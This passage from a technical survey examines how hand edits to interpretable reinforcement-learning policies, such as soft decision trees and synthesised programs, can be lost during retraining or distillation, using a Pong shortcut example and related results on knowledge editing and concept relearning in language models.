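Adding LazyEnemy states to the projection's data would help the projection distinguish the two. In the example, the summed policy moves at 0.30 in such a state, while a program that uses Enemy.y moves at −1.20, so the synthesis method would measure a large error. PROPEL already keeps states from earlier rounds and relabels them with the current summed policy's actions, so adding these states would be a small change. This works only if the correction is too weak to spoil the summed policy in those states.

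Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, built a version of PROPEL that does carry a chosen property through every round. Their system, REVEL, starts from a hand-written controller $g$ and a proof that $g$ never leaves a set of safe states $\phi$. During training, the policy is

$$h(s) = \begin{cases} f(s) & \text{if } f(s) \text{ is certain to lead to a state in } \phi,\\ g(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

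The network can therefore learn freely without making the policy unsafe. The projection is limited to controllers that can be proved safe, and it produces a new proof along with the new controller. Both steps need this restriction, because a projection that only imitated the network could produce an unsafe program, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

REVEL preserves the safety property, but each round may rewrite the controller's code. Anderson and colleagues also tested a version that never changes the hand-written controller, and its policies performed worse than those from the full method. Freezing a person's code can therefore reduce performance even where it keeps the system safe. REVEL also needs a model that gives the worst possible result of each action.

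For the Pong edit, a useful property to prove is that changing Enemy.y alone never changes the action. Proving safety would be less useful, since a program with the shortcut might also pass. The Enemy.y property is easy to check in a short program, and such checks can be fast. Verma and colleagues used Z3 to prove in 0.49 seconds that one of PROPEL's racing programs never changes its acceleration sharply while the engine speed is nearly steady. Someone could run a check like this after every projection and reject any program that fails.

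A program can also be refined further without being turned back into a network. In *Iterative Policy Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis* (2026), a language model writes a policy program with adjustable numbers, and a fitting step sets those numbers from demonstrations. The language model then writes code to analyse how the policy behaves and revises the program. This repeats for up to six rounds by default. Fitting can change the 2 in the edited Pong line but cannot replace Ball.y with Enemy.y, so the variable can change only when the language model rewrites the program.

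## How does a trainable tree start from human rules and keep learning?

MORL and PROPEL both translate a trained policy back into a program, and this translation can lose an edit. A *soft tree* needs less translation because it is a decision tree that gradient descent can train directly. Each of its tests gives a probability for each branch instead of a yes or no, so the output changes smoothly with the thresholds. A person can write rules into the tree before training, which researchers call a *warm start* because learning begins from that person's policy instead of random parameters.

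Silva and Gombolay (2019) introduced ProLoNet, short for propositional logic net, in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*. It is a soft tree designed to start from human rules and keep learning.

### From a written rule to numbers

Each test in a ProLoNet has one weight per input, a threshold $c$ and a steepness $\alpha$. For a state $x$, its output is

$$D = \sigma\big(\alpha(w \cdot x - c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

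$w \cdot x$ is the weighted sum of the inputs, and $D$ is the probability that the test counts as true. $D$ is 0.5 when the sum equals the threshold, and it approaches 1 as the sum rises above the threshold and 0 as the sum falls below it.

The program translates a written rule mechanically. For each test, it sets the weight of the tested input to 1, all other weights to 0, and $c$ to the value in the rule. For each action, it creates a leaf with a 1 for that action and a 0 for every other action.

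Silva and Gombolay illustrate this with the pole-balancing task CartPole. Suppose a person says that the cart should move left if it is right of the centre, and right otherwise. The state has four numbers, the first of which is the cart's position, and the centre is at 0. The test therefore gets $w = [1, 0, 0, 0]$ and $c = 0$, and the two leaves are $[1, 0]$ for left and $[0, 1]$ for right. In the state $[2, 1, 0, 3]$, with $\alpha = 1$,

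$$D = \sigma(2) \approx 0.88, \qquad 0.88\,[1, 0] + 0.12\,[0, 1] = [0.88,\ 0.12].$$

The cart moves left with a probability of 88%, where an ordinary tree would always move left.

A final softmax, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities, also appears in the text but not in the worked example. Including it would lower the 88% to 68%. With 44 possible actions, as in one of the experiments below, the action a person chose would start with a probability of only about 6%. Anyone reusing the method should check whether their code includes the softmax.

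In a larger tree, the probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. If a leaf requires the first test to be true and the second to be false, that product is $D_1(1 - D_2)$. The policy multiplies each leaf's action weights by the leaf's probability and adds up the results, so every leaf contributes a little to every decision. Editing one test in a soft tree therefore slightly changes the action probabilities almost everywhere, whereas in an ordinary, or *crisp*, tree the same edit directly affects only the states that reach that test.

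### How strictly the tree follows the rule

The steepness $\alpha$ controls how closely a soft tree resembles a crisp one. At 0, every test is equally likely to go either way, and at high values nearly every test gives a clear yes or no. Silva and Gombolay start it at 1 and let training adjust it. They want some uncertainty at first, because an agent that sometimes departs from the person's rules can discover better ones.

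The effect of a given $\alpha$ depends on the scale of the inputs. Take the three-test Pong tree from the beginning, with Enemy.y already replaced by Ball.y. The test Player.y − Ball.y > 0.1 becomes a weight of 1 for Player.y, a weight of −1 for Ball.y and a threshold of 0.1. Suppose that the ball is at x = 0.4 and y = 0.1, and the agent's paddle is at y = 0.5. The crisp tree always moves the paddle up in this state. By the formula above, the soft version does this:

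| α | UP | NOOP | DOWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| 5 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 0.3% | almost 0% |

With coordinates between −1 and 1, a starting value of 1 would make play hesitant before any training, even if the rules were sound. A person loading an edited tree would need a higher value or larger units. The weight of Enemy.y in this tree is 0, but it is trainable, so gradient descent can change it.

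### Adding new tests

A person's tree may have only a few tests, which limits what it can learn. Silva and Gombolay therefore let it grow. The program keeps a second, deeper copy in which a random new test with two random leaves replaces each leaf. The smaller tree plays, and both trees learn from its games. After each game, the program compares how undecided their leaves are. It measures this by the entropy $H$, which is 0 for a leaf that always picks the same action and highest for a leaf that picks all actions equally often. The smaller tree takes over the new test and its two leaves if

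$$H(\text{old leaf}) > H(\text{new leaf 1}) + H(\text{new leaf 2}) + 0.1.$$

A leaf that picks left and right equally often has an entropy of 0.69. If the new leaves each pick one direction 95% of the time, their entropies are 0.20 each and the right-hand side of the rule is 0.50, so the tree grows. The paper's own example uses 90%, which raises the right-hand side to 0.75, so under the printed rule the leaf would narrowly fail to split.

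A leaf written by a person starts with an entropy of 0, so it can't satisfy this condition and grow until training has raised its entropy. New tests therefore appear where training has already weakened the person's rule. These tests may use any input, including one the person deliberately left out of the original rules.

### What training added to the rules

The hardest of Silva and Gombolay's tasks was a full game of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build an army and attack. The agent received 193 numbers describing the game and chose among 44 high-level actions. Its starting tree had ten tests. It first checked for urgent matters such as defending and harvesting, and then followed a fixed order of construction. These are its win rates against the game's built-in opponents:

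| Opponent | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 14.1% | 100% |
| Easy | 10.9% | 100% |
| Medium | 11.3% | 82.2% |
| Hard | 10.7% | 26% |

No other agent won a single game in 5,000 attempts, even against the easiest opponent. One of them, called LOKI, was an ordinary network that first imitated the same hand-written rules for 1,000 games and then learned from reward. The rules alone won more than one game in ten without any training, so imitation evidently didn't give the network even that much skill. Bhupatiraju and colleagues saw a milder loss of skill when they copied their repaired CartPole tree into a network. Writing the rules directly into the parameters avoids the copying step.

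Training needed some help in this game, so after each update the program checked whether the agent had become more likely to win, and it reversed updates that made winning less likely. An update could still change any rule as long as it didn't reduce the agent's chance of winning.

Silva and Gombolay also asked whether people without special training could write useful starting rules. They recruited 15 participants aged 21 to 29, mostly computer science students, for a simulation in which two drones follow two spreading wildfires. The participants built a tree from ready-made conditions, such as whether a fire lay to the west, and chose which way to fly in each case. The score is the negative of the distance between drones and fires, so the best possible score is 0.

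| Starting point | Median score before training | Median score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' trees | −23 | −7.9 |
| Random soft tree | −87 | −52 |

The participants' trees were better before training than the random tree was after it, and training then improved them significantly. The participants' scores also became more varied, with the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half) growing from 19 to 29. The ready-made conditions may have made the task easier, because the researchers had already chosen which features were worth testing.

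People can also supply starting rules in ordinary language. In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2021) collected 400 pairs of trees and written descriptions from online workers and trained a network to turn a description into a tree. The network got the whole tree right for 87% of descriptions in a taxi task and 81% in a motorway-driving task. The trees gave useful warm starts in both tasks, though some began training with errors.

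### What happens to mistakes in the starting rules

People make such errors without a translator too. One participant in the wildfire study wrote a strategy in which the drone should move east if its target was to the west. Silva and Gombolay tested how much errors matter by randomly reversing the sign of about 5%, 10% or 15% of the starting tree's parameters. Reversing a weight reverses the direction of a test, and reversing a leaf's entry for the recommended action makes that action the least likely.

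They ran this test on CartPole, on the spacecraft task LunarLander and on a StarCraft II minigame in which three soldiers hunt small enemies called Zerglings. The rewards are in thousands:

| Starting tree | CartPole | LunarLander | Zerglings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rules | 449 | 86 | 8.9 |
| Correct rules, no growth | 415 | 49 | 8.8 |
| 5% reversed | 426 | 50 | 5.1 |
| 10% reversed | 369 | 45 | 5.9 |
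| 15% reversed | 424 | 45 | 4.1 |
| Random | 401 | 55 | −1.3 |

In CartPole, the starting rules made little difference. Trees with 15% of their parameters reversed did about as well as those with 5%, and even random trees came close to the best result. Silva and Gombolay conclude that training can overcome a bad start in simple tasks. In LunarLander, a few mistakes in the starting rules erased the advantage over a random start, although results varied so much between runs that the size of that advantage is uncertain.

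The Zerglings result is the most informative for someone who edits policies. The damaged trees earned far more reward than the random ones, so their remaining rules were still useful. But they earned only about half to two thirds as much as the intact tree, so training did not make up for the mistakes. In a hard task, the rules a person writes, right or wrong, can evidently affect the result for a long time.

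These numbers don't show whether training ever undid the parameter reversals. A single game of CartPole gives a reward of at most 500, so rewards in the hundreds of thousands are probably totals over a whole training run. Such totals include the early games, in which a damaged tree plays badly even if training repairs it later. Some reversals may also have changed nothing, since most weights in a written rule are 0.

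A reversed rule usually lowers the reward, which pushes training to correct it. The Pong edit hardly affects the ordinary score, so there is little pressure during training to reverse it or to keep it. The parameters may change anyway. Silva and Gombolay compared trees saved during training with the starting trees and found that the policies kept departing from their original form. They measured the average change over many parameters, which doesn't show whether a threshold moved slightly or a rule disappeared.

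In the full StarCraft game, trees with few tests improved while staying close to the human-written policy they started from, whereas trees with too many parameters often got worse quickly. Silva and Gombolay suggest that many small changes added up in the larger trees. Starting with a small tree therefore probably makes the person's rules easier to recognise after training.

The learning algorithm can also affect whether training preserves a correct starting rule. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) examined a soft tree that starts with the correct threshold. The agent moves along a row of four positions and earns a reward in the middle two, so the best threshold is halfway between them, at 2.5. They calculated where the updates to the threshold cancel out and training could stop. With a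 policy-gradient method there was one such point, at about 2.465 or 2.535 depending on the starting position. With Q-learning, a value-based method, there were five, and only one was at 2.5. Q-learning could therefore settle on a wrong threshold even when a person had supplied the right one. The ProLoNet experiments all used PPO, a policy-gradient method.

### Making the tree crisp again

After training, a soft tree is hard to read. Each test may combine all the inputs with different weights, and each decision is a mixture of all the leaves. To inspect the policy or edit it again, a person first needs a crisp version. Silva, Killian and colleagues make one in three steps:

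1. In each test, keep only the input with the largest weight.
2. Divide the threshold by that weight, so that the test can compare it with the raw input.
3. In each leaf, keep only the most probable action.

They compared trained soft trees with the crisp trees made from them, and with ordinary trees fitted to the recorded actions of the best policy in each task. Higher scores are better throughout.

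| Task | Soft tree | Same tree made crisp | Tree fitted to recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 499.5 | 66.3 |
| LunarLander | 97.9 | −88 | −280.9 |
| Wildfire tracking | −32.0 | −36.4 | −67.9 |
| Zerglings | 6.6 | 4.2 | −3.0 |

The conversion barely hurt performance in CartPole but ruined the LunarLander policy. It can do even more damage to a *rule list*, a tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action. In the Zerglings game, a rule list scored 11.3 before the conversion and 0.7 after it. The trees in the last column of the table are a weak baseline because they learned only from the original policy's own games, without the corrections that DAgger or VIPER would have added.

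These steps would destroy the repair in the edited Pong tree even if training had left it untouched. The test Player.y − Ball.y > 0.1 has a weight of 1 for Player.y and −1 for Ball.y. The first step keeps only Player.y, so the test becomes Player.y > 0.1 and no longer depends on the ball's position. If the paddle is at 0.5 and the ball is lower on the screen, at 0.8, the crisp tree moves the paddle up, away from the ball. Supplying the difference between the two heights as a single input would avoid this, because the test would then need only one weight. INTERPRETER's trees already use such differences.

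A full cycle of editing involves two conversions, and either can change the policy. Loading a crisp tree into a soft one blurs its decisions unless $\alpha$ is high enough, and making the trained tree crisp again keeps only one weight in each test. If an edit has vanished, the user would have to compare the policy before and after each conversion to tell whether training removed it.

### Training a crisp tree directly

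The second conversion is unnecessary if the tree stays crisp during training. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, a method that keeps the tree crisp. Each test stores a score and a threshold for every input. When the policy acts, the test uses only the input with the highest score and sends the state down exactly one branch.

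Gradient descent cannot train a crisp test directly. Suppose an input exceeds its threshold by 0.3. The sigmoid gives 0.57, which SYMPOL rounds up to 1. Moving the threshold slightly would still give 1, so the true gradient is zero and the threshold would never change. SYMPOL therefore calculates the gradient as if it had not rounded, using the sigmoid's slope at that point, about 0.24. This trick, known as a *straight-through operator*, makes the gradient inexact, but the tree a person reads is exactly the one that chose actions during training.

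Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with several alternatives on five control tasks. The distilled trees come from a simplified version of VIPER and have up to eight levels of tests.

| Task | Neural network | Soft tree | Soft tree made crisp | Distilled tree | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 128 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −77 | −205 | −75 | −80 |
| LunarLander | 241 | −124 | −221 | −150 | −57 |
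| MountainCar (continuous) | 95 | −4 | −10 | 96 | 94 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −310 | −1,343 | −854 | −323 |

Making the soft tree crisp lowered the CartPole score from 500 to 128 here, compared with a drop of half a point in the earlier experiments by Silva, Killian and colleagues. In LunarLander the score fell by about 97 points, compared with 186 in theirs, but the soft tree was already playing badly. The size of the drop evidently depends on the details of training, so a good result in one implementation doesn't guarantee one in another.

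SYMPOL matched or beat the soft tree in nearly every task and lost no performance in conversion. It still fell far short of the network in LunarLander. Distilled trees did about as well as SYMPOL in Acrobot and MountainCar, so distillation can be good enough when the policy is easy to copy. SYMPOL's trees were fairly small, averaging 50.5 nodes after pruning, compared with 291.6 for the distilled trees in the table.

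Marton (2026) points out another advantage in his doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*. CART chooses one test at a time, while gradient descent adjusts all the tests together, which could help with cases like the Tennis program.

Training a crisp tree is less stable than training a soft one, because changing a test near the top can send many states to different leaves. SYMPOL counters this by collecting more and more experience between updates, up to 128 times the initial amount. It also uses weight decay, which steadily shrinks the input scores and the numbers in the leaves, but not the thresholds. This keeps the scores close together, so a test can more easily switch to another input, including one that a person has removed.

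Marton and colleagues did not start SYMPOL from human rules, but a person could write such rules into its parameters by giving the chosen input the highest score and setting its threshold. However, each test uses a single input, so the Pong repair would again require the difference in heights as an extra input.

The researchers did use a SYMPOL tree to discover that an agent had learned a shortcut. In DistShift, a small grid world, the agent has to reach a goal while avoiding lava. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved this task consistently, but its tree showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Networks trained on the same task failed in the same way, but nobody could have found the reason by reading their weights.

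The researchers fixed this by changing the training rather than the tree. They retrained SYMPOL with the goal and the lava in random positions, and the agent using the new tree looked for the goal and walked to it. Wall-following no longer earned a reliable reward. In the original grid it still would have, whatever a person had written into the tree.

### Editing a cooking partner

The cooking-game study by Paleja and colleagues, described earlier, tested whether people can improve a trained tree. Its trees also used the straight-through trick, so participants saw the actual policy. The tests at the branches were crisp, but each leaf held probabilities for several actions because trees with a single action per leaf had learned less well. Paleja and colleagues started training with 256 leaves per tree, then pruned them to two or three.

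The five groups of ten differed in what happened between rounds:

| Group | Partner | Between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Tree, visible | The person could change the tree, without a time limit |
| Retraining | Tree, visible | The program trained the tree for five minutes |
| Viewing | Tree, visible | Nothing changed |
| Hidden tree | Tree, not visible | Nothing changed |
| Network | Neural network | Nothing changed |

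In the retraining group, the program built a model of the person's play from recent rounds and then trained the tree to cooperate with that model. If the new tree did worse in simulation, the program kept the old one. Everyone played four rounds in each kitchen, and sessions averaged about 71 minutes.

The trees were weaker than the network from the start. With simulated partners, they averaged 315 points in the kitchen that required cooperation, while the network averaged 403. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, the trees averaged 171 and the network 295. The researchers also wrote two simple strategies for that kitchen. In one, two players worked separately and scored 306. In the other, they shared ingredients and scored 408. Paleja and colleagues call it a critical negative result that none of the learning methods matched the second strategy.

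In the optional kitchen, scores rose significantly over the four rounds only in the editing and retraining groups. The network's group reached higher best scores than the retraining, viewing and hidden-tree groups, but its lead over the editing group was not significant. A few changes by hand could therefore make up for much of the tree's initial weakness. The starting tree also had a lot of room for improvement, since it scored well below even the strategy in which the players ignored each other.

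Editing helped less in the kitchen that required cooperation. The editing group's scores dropped after the first round and then recovered, with no significant overall change. Still, several people in that group beat the network group's best score in the third and fourth rounds. Paleja and colleagues suspect the teams were still working out a strategy and needed more rounds. With only ten people per group, the study could also have missed a moderate improvement.

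In the optional kitchen, participants who edited the tree described the cooperation as more fluent than did those whose partner retrained itself, although both groups had improved. The editing tool was a weak point, with an average usability rating of 58 out of 100 and a standard deviation of almost 28. Most participants were engineering students, so people with less technical experience might find it even harder to use.

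No group in the study could both edit its trees and have the program retrain them. A sixth group, with five minutes of training after each human edit, would have shown which edits remained after training.

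## Why might a shortcut return when an edited policy is trained again?

No published study appears to have edited a tree or program by hand, trained the edited policy further and then tested whether the old shortcut had come back. Several studies did part of this:

| Study | Edit by hand | Further training | Test for the old fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohler and colleagues, Pong | Yes | No | Yes, in LazyEnemy |
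| Delfosse and colleagues, Pong | Removed an input | New agent from scratch | Yes, in LazyEnemy |
| Bhupatiraju and colleagues, CartPole | Yes | Yes | No, only the score |
| Silva and Gombolay, several games | Wrote the starting rules | Yes | No, there was no old fault |
| Paleja and colleagues, cooking game | In one group | In another group | No, only the score |
| Ringer and Tokic, control tasks | No, software pruned the tree | No | No, only the score |

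The CartPole experiment comes closest to testing whether a shortcut returns. After repairing the tree by hand, Bhupatiraju and colleagues trained a network copy of it for up to 250 rounds, but they reported only the reward. The best repaired policy's score dropped slightly during the first 25 rounds, which could be a partial return of the old fault or noise. It would have helped to count how often the retrained network chose the original tree's action in states where the original and repaired trees choose different actions.

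### The same experiment on language models

Researchers have run the full sequence of editing, training and testing on language models. *Knowledge editing* changes a fact that a model has stored, such as the city where a company has its headquarters, by altering some of the model's weights directly. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited models in this way, trained them further on unrelated questions and then asked about the edited facts. They covered 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and training method. These are the shares of edits that worked, for 1,000 edits and a training method called LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices:

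| Model | Editing method | Before further training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% |
| GPT2-XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% |
| Llama2 | MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% |
| Llama2 | AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% |

The losses varied a lot. When Cheng and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the AlphaEdit edits in GPT-J were hardly affected, but only 24.4% of those in Llama2 still worked. Wen and Zhang (2025) also found, in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, that further training erases edited facts much more readily than facts from a model's original training.

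When an edit stops working, the model may give a third answer rather than return to the old fact. One of the two test sets, CounterFact, comes closer to measuring a return, because it counts an edit as successful if the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one. On that set, LoRA training reduced AlphaEdit's success in Llama2 from 99.1% to 52.4%, but did not reduce it in GPT-J. A model with no preference between the two answers would also score about 50%, so the Llama2 result may reflect a lack of preference more than a return to the old fact.

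AlphaEdit places its changes where they barely affect the model's other knowledge. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may make the changes fragile, because training can overwrite them without increasing the loss. The Pong edit is similar, because replacing the opponent's height with the ball's hardly changes the score in the ordinary game. But this doesn't explain why training would move the weights at all. A soft tree with a single test is small enough for us to work out why.

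### Two weights with the same gradient

What follows is a calculation under simple assumptions, not an experimental result. Let $b$ be the height of the ball relative to the player's paddle, and $e$ the height of the opponent's paddle relative to the player's. A soft test adds them up with two weights,

$$z = w_b\,b + w_e\,e,$$

and the paddle moves towards positive heights if $z$ is positive and towards negative heights if it is negative. The old policy has the weights $(w_b, w_e) = (0, 1)$ and follows the opponent. A person edits them to $(1, 0)$, so that the policy follows the ball.

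Now suppose that $e = b$ in every state during retraining. For a loss $L$, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_b} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,b, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_e} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,e,$$

and these are equal. Plain gradient descent therefore changes both weights by the same amount at every step. Their difference stays at 1 however long training lasts, and even noise in the games can't alter it, because every state affects both weights equally.

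The sum of the weights can still change, and it will often grow because larger weights make the correct action more probable. If both weights grow by 0.5, they become (1.5, 0.5). The table shows the test's input $z$ for these and other weights, in an ordinary state and in a LazyEnemy state where the opponent's paddle has stayed far away on the other side.

| Weights (ball, opponent) | How the policy gets there | Ordinary: b = 4, e = 4 | LazyEnemy: b = 4, e = −20 |
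|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | Before the edit | 4 | −20 |
| (1, 0) | After the edit | 4 | 4 |
| (1.25, 0.25) | Both weights grow by 0.25 | 6 | 0 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | Both weights grow by 0.5 | 8 | −4 |
| (1, 1) | Long training with weight decay | 8 | −16 |
| (0, 2) | Complete return of the shortcut | 8 | −40 |

With weights (1.5, 0.5), the paddle moves away from the ball in the LazyEnemy state, even though the ball's weight is still three times the opponent's. This happens whenever the opponent's paddle is on the opposite side from the ball and more than three times as far away. In ordinary play, this policy is indistinguishable from one with weights (2, 0).

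In a ProLoNet, training can also make a test more decisive by raising its steepness α. The weights then change less, but still enough to undo the edit in this example. If α starts at 1 and has the same step size as the weights, the weights reach about (1.27, 0.27) by the time the test is twice as decisive, slightly past the values at which the paddle starts to move the wrong way.

The change could also be fast. Silva and Gombolay trained their trees with RMSProp, a version of gradient descent that rescales each step so that a parameter with a steady gradient moves by roughly the learning rate each time. At their learning rate of 0.01 for simple control tasks, a weight would take about 25 updates to grow by 0.25. At the 0.0001 they used for StarCraft II, it would take about 2,500. The two weights have identical gradients, so the rescaled steps move both by the same amount.

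However, if the edited test starts out too decisive, training may instead shrink both weights, for example to (0.8, −0.2). In the LazyEnemy state, the input is then 7.2 and the paddle moves in the correct direction.

#### Weight decay and a flickering ball

Many training programs use weight decay, which removes a small fraction of each weight at every step. This does act on the difference between the two weights. With a step size $\eta$ and a decay rate $\lambda$, the difference after $n$ steps is

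$$w_b - w_e = (1 - \eta\lambda)^n.$$

If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.0001, the difference halves about every 6,900 steps. Meanwhile, the reward keeps the sum of the weights from shrinking to zero, so the policy drifts towards an equal split. Weight decay reduces the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest at (1, 1) when the weights add up to 2. The drift stops there, so decay alone would bring back half of the shortcut.

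A flickering ball could bring back the whole shortcut. Suppose the ball's input is 0 in a quarter of the frames because the game didn't draw the ball, while the opponent's input is always correct. In those frames, the gradient for the ball's weight is zero, so only changes to the opponent's weight can improve the action. Suppose also that the best input for the test is twice the ball's true height. The two weights must then add up to 2 in frames with a visible ball, and the opponent's weight must be 2 in frames without one. Both conditions hold only if the ball's weight is 0 and the opponent's is 2, so training would move towards following the opponent and ignoring the ball. The effect would be weaker if the program filled the gaps with the ball's last known position. Delfosse and colleagues proposed flicker as a possible cause of the original shortcut, but nobody has measured how strongly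 it acts in Pong.

Training can also work against the shortcut's return. The opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so $e$ and $b$ are not exactly equal. Where they differ, following the ball wins more rallies, so training should strengthen the ball's weight. The difference matters most when the player's paddle is almost in place, because $b$ may then be only a few pixels and the opponent can trail the ball by just as much. The calculation therefore can't predict whether the shortcut would return in real Pong. It does show that an edit can fail even when nothing rewards undoing it, and that checking whether the edited weight is still large isn't enough to show that the edit still works.

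### States that retraining does not visit

The damage in this example appears only in LazyEnemy states, which ordinary Pong never produces. Experiments with neural networks show that policies can get much worse in such states. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) took policies that already had useful skills and trained them further on tasks that required those skills only later.

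In one task, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, remove a bolt from a wall and then push an object around a wall. The starting policy could already do the last two stages, but it forgot them while learning the first two. After 100,000 steps, its success rate on the final stage was 0, although it still gave a high probability to the right actions in some states. The robot arm later relearned that stage, but with a different policy from the original. Ordinary further training did no better on this task than training from scratch.

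Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A policy that had trained only on Room 7 and the rooms after it was trained further, starting from the first room. Its success rate in Room 7 fell considerably. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started to reach Room 7 again, but it never returned to its original level.

Wołczyk and colleagues also built a tiny example in which the cause is easy to see. An agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple and then walks left to bring it home. It observes a single number $o$, which is $-c$ on the way out and $c$ on the way back, and moves right with probability

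$$\sigma(v\,o + u),$$

where $v$ is a weight and $u$ a constant. The agent first learns only the way back, where $o$ is always $c$. As with the ball and the opponent, this training can't separate the two parameters, because only the total $vc + u$ affects the action.

How the total is divided depends on $c$. Starting from zero, gradient descent gives $v$ a share $c$ times as large as that of $u$. Suppose that training stops when the total reaches −3, an invented value that makes the agent walk left 95% of the time:

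| c | v | u | Chance of moving right on the way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.2 | −0.6 | 86% |
| 0.5 | −1.2 | −2.4 | 14% |

Both agents are equally good at getting home. On the full task, the first starts out toward the apple, but the second walks away from it. Training therefore raises $u$ until the second agent walks right, which also weakens its tendency to walk left on the way home. If the apple is far away, the agent can lose that tendency before it reaches the apple. In experiments by Wołczyk and colleagues, smaller values of $c$ and longer distances caused more forgetting.

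Copying a policy imperfectly can start the same process. One network for the dungeon game NetHack had learned from 115 billion recorded steps of a rule-based program. It scored over 5,000 points but rarely left the first level, so further training gave it little practice on the deeper ones. During that training, its performance deteriorated and didn't recover. The network that Bhupatiraju and colleagues made from their repaired CartPole tree was also an imperfect copy, though CartPole is a much simpler task.

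These experiments measured the loss of skills and did not test whether old rules returned. In an edited Pong policy, retraining could damage the ability to follow the ball while the opponent stands still. The score in LazyEnemy would then fall whether or not the policy had gone back to following the opponent. A person would need to vary the opponent's height in recorded states to find out whether it had.

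### Distilling again from the old teacher

The shortcut can also return if someone makes a new copy of the teacher instead of training the edited policy. INTERPRETER, like VIPER, takes every action in its data from the teacher and uses CART to build a new tree from scratch in each round, so the new copy doesn't include the edits.

If a person puts an edited tree into this loop, the tree determines which states enter the data, but the actions still come from the teacher, which may follow the opponent. CART has no access to the edited tree, so it can't copy lines from it. Choosing the best tree at the end doesn't protect the edit either, because the trees are compared by their score in the ordinary game. PROPEL's projection step has a similar weakness, but the policy it copies at least contains the edited program.

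CART is also sensitive to very small differences between features. To compare tests, it measures how mixed the actions remain on each side with the Gini impurity

$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of action $k$. Take 1,000 recorded states, half with the action UP and half with DOWN. If the best test on the ball's height puts 3% of the states on the wrong side, the impurity falls from 0.5 to 0.058. If the best test on the opponent's height puts 2% on the wrong side, it falls to 0.039, and CART picks the opponent. Ten states out of 1,000 decide which variable goes into the program. Gradient descent would have divided the weight between the two features, but CART gives the whole test to one of them.

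The opponent's height may well have this small advantage, either because the teacher follows the opponent or because the ball flickers. Larger trees also give the opponent's height more chances to appear. Ringer and Tokic, who distilled their trees with the method of Kohler and colleagues, found that when the limit on leaves is high, even a simple task like CartPole produces a tree far larger than the task needs. A tree with hundreds of spare tests might use the ball at the top and the opponent's paddle further down, where a reader is less likely to notice it.

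Adding LazyEnemy states to the data could make the shortcut more likely to return if the actions come from an unedited teacher. In ordinary states, both features predict the teacher's action almost equally well. In LazyEnemy states the features differ, and if the teacher follows the opponent there, only the opponent's height predicts its action. CART would then be much more likely to choose Enemy.y. These states help only if their actions come from a policy that follows the ball, such as the edited program.

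### Inputs that reveal the removed one

A person may remove Enemy.y from the permitted inputs and still leave other inputs that carry nearly the same information. The agents of Delfosse and colleagues can receive the current and previous position of each object, as well as distances, speeds and the midpoint between two objects. If only the opponent's current height is missing, a policy can recover it from several of these *proxy features*:

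| Remaining input | How to recover the opponent's height |
|---|---|
| Opponent's previous height | Use it directly; the error is at most one frame of movement |
| Vertical distance between the paddles | Add it to, or subtract it from, the player's height |
| Midpoint between the paddles | Double its height and subtract the player's height |

Removing a feature may not remove the shortcut that relied on it. Delfosse and colleagues mention that a user can stop the program from calculating the distance between the two paddles. But their design also allows the raw positions to pass directly to the part that chooses the action. If both paddles' heights are still available there, a network can do the subtraction itself.

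INTERPRETER's inputs also include previous positions, so a newly fitted Pong program could contain a test like `Player.y − previous Enemy.y`. The comparison described earlier, which changes Enemy.y in recorded states and counts how often the action changes, would give a count of zero because the program doesn't read Enemy.y, even though it still follows the opponent one frame late. To detect this, the comparison has to consistently change every input that depends on the opponent's position.

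Correlation alone can't identify proxies in Pong, because Ball.y, the feature the policy ought to use, is one of the best predictors of the opponent's height in ordinary play. LazyEnemy separates proxies from Ball.y, because proxies stay still when the opponent does, while the ball keeps moving. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent entirely and trained a new agent on ordinary Pong, the agent did not have the fault. This suggests that the shortcut can't easily return if no proxies are left, although the new agent had never learned the shortcut.

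Something similar to a proxy can also form inside a network. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained small language models to find names in text and then located the neurons that responded most strongly to names of places. They set the weights of the top half of all neurons, ranked by this response, to zero and trained the models again. For the model DistilBERT, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, changed as follows:

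| Stage | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.937 |
| After removal | 0.034 |
| After 2 rounds of retraining | 0.915 |
| After 8 rounds of retraining | 0.928 |
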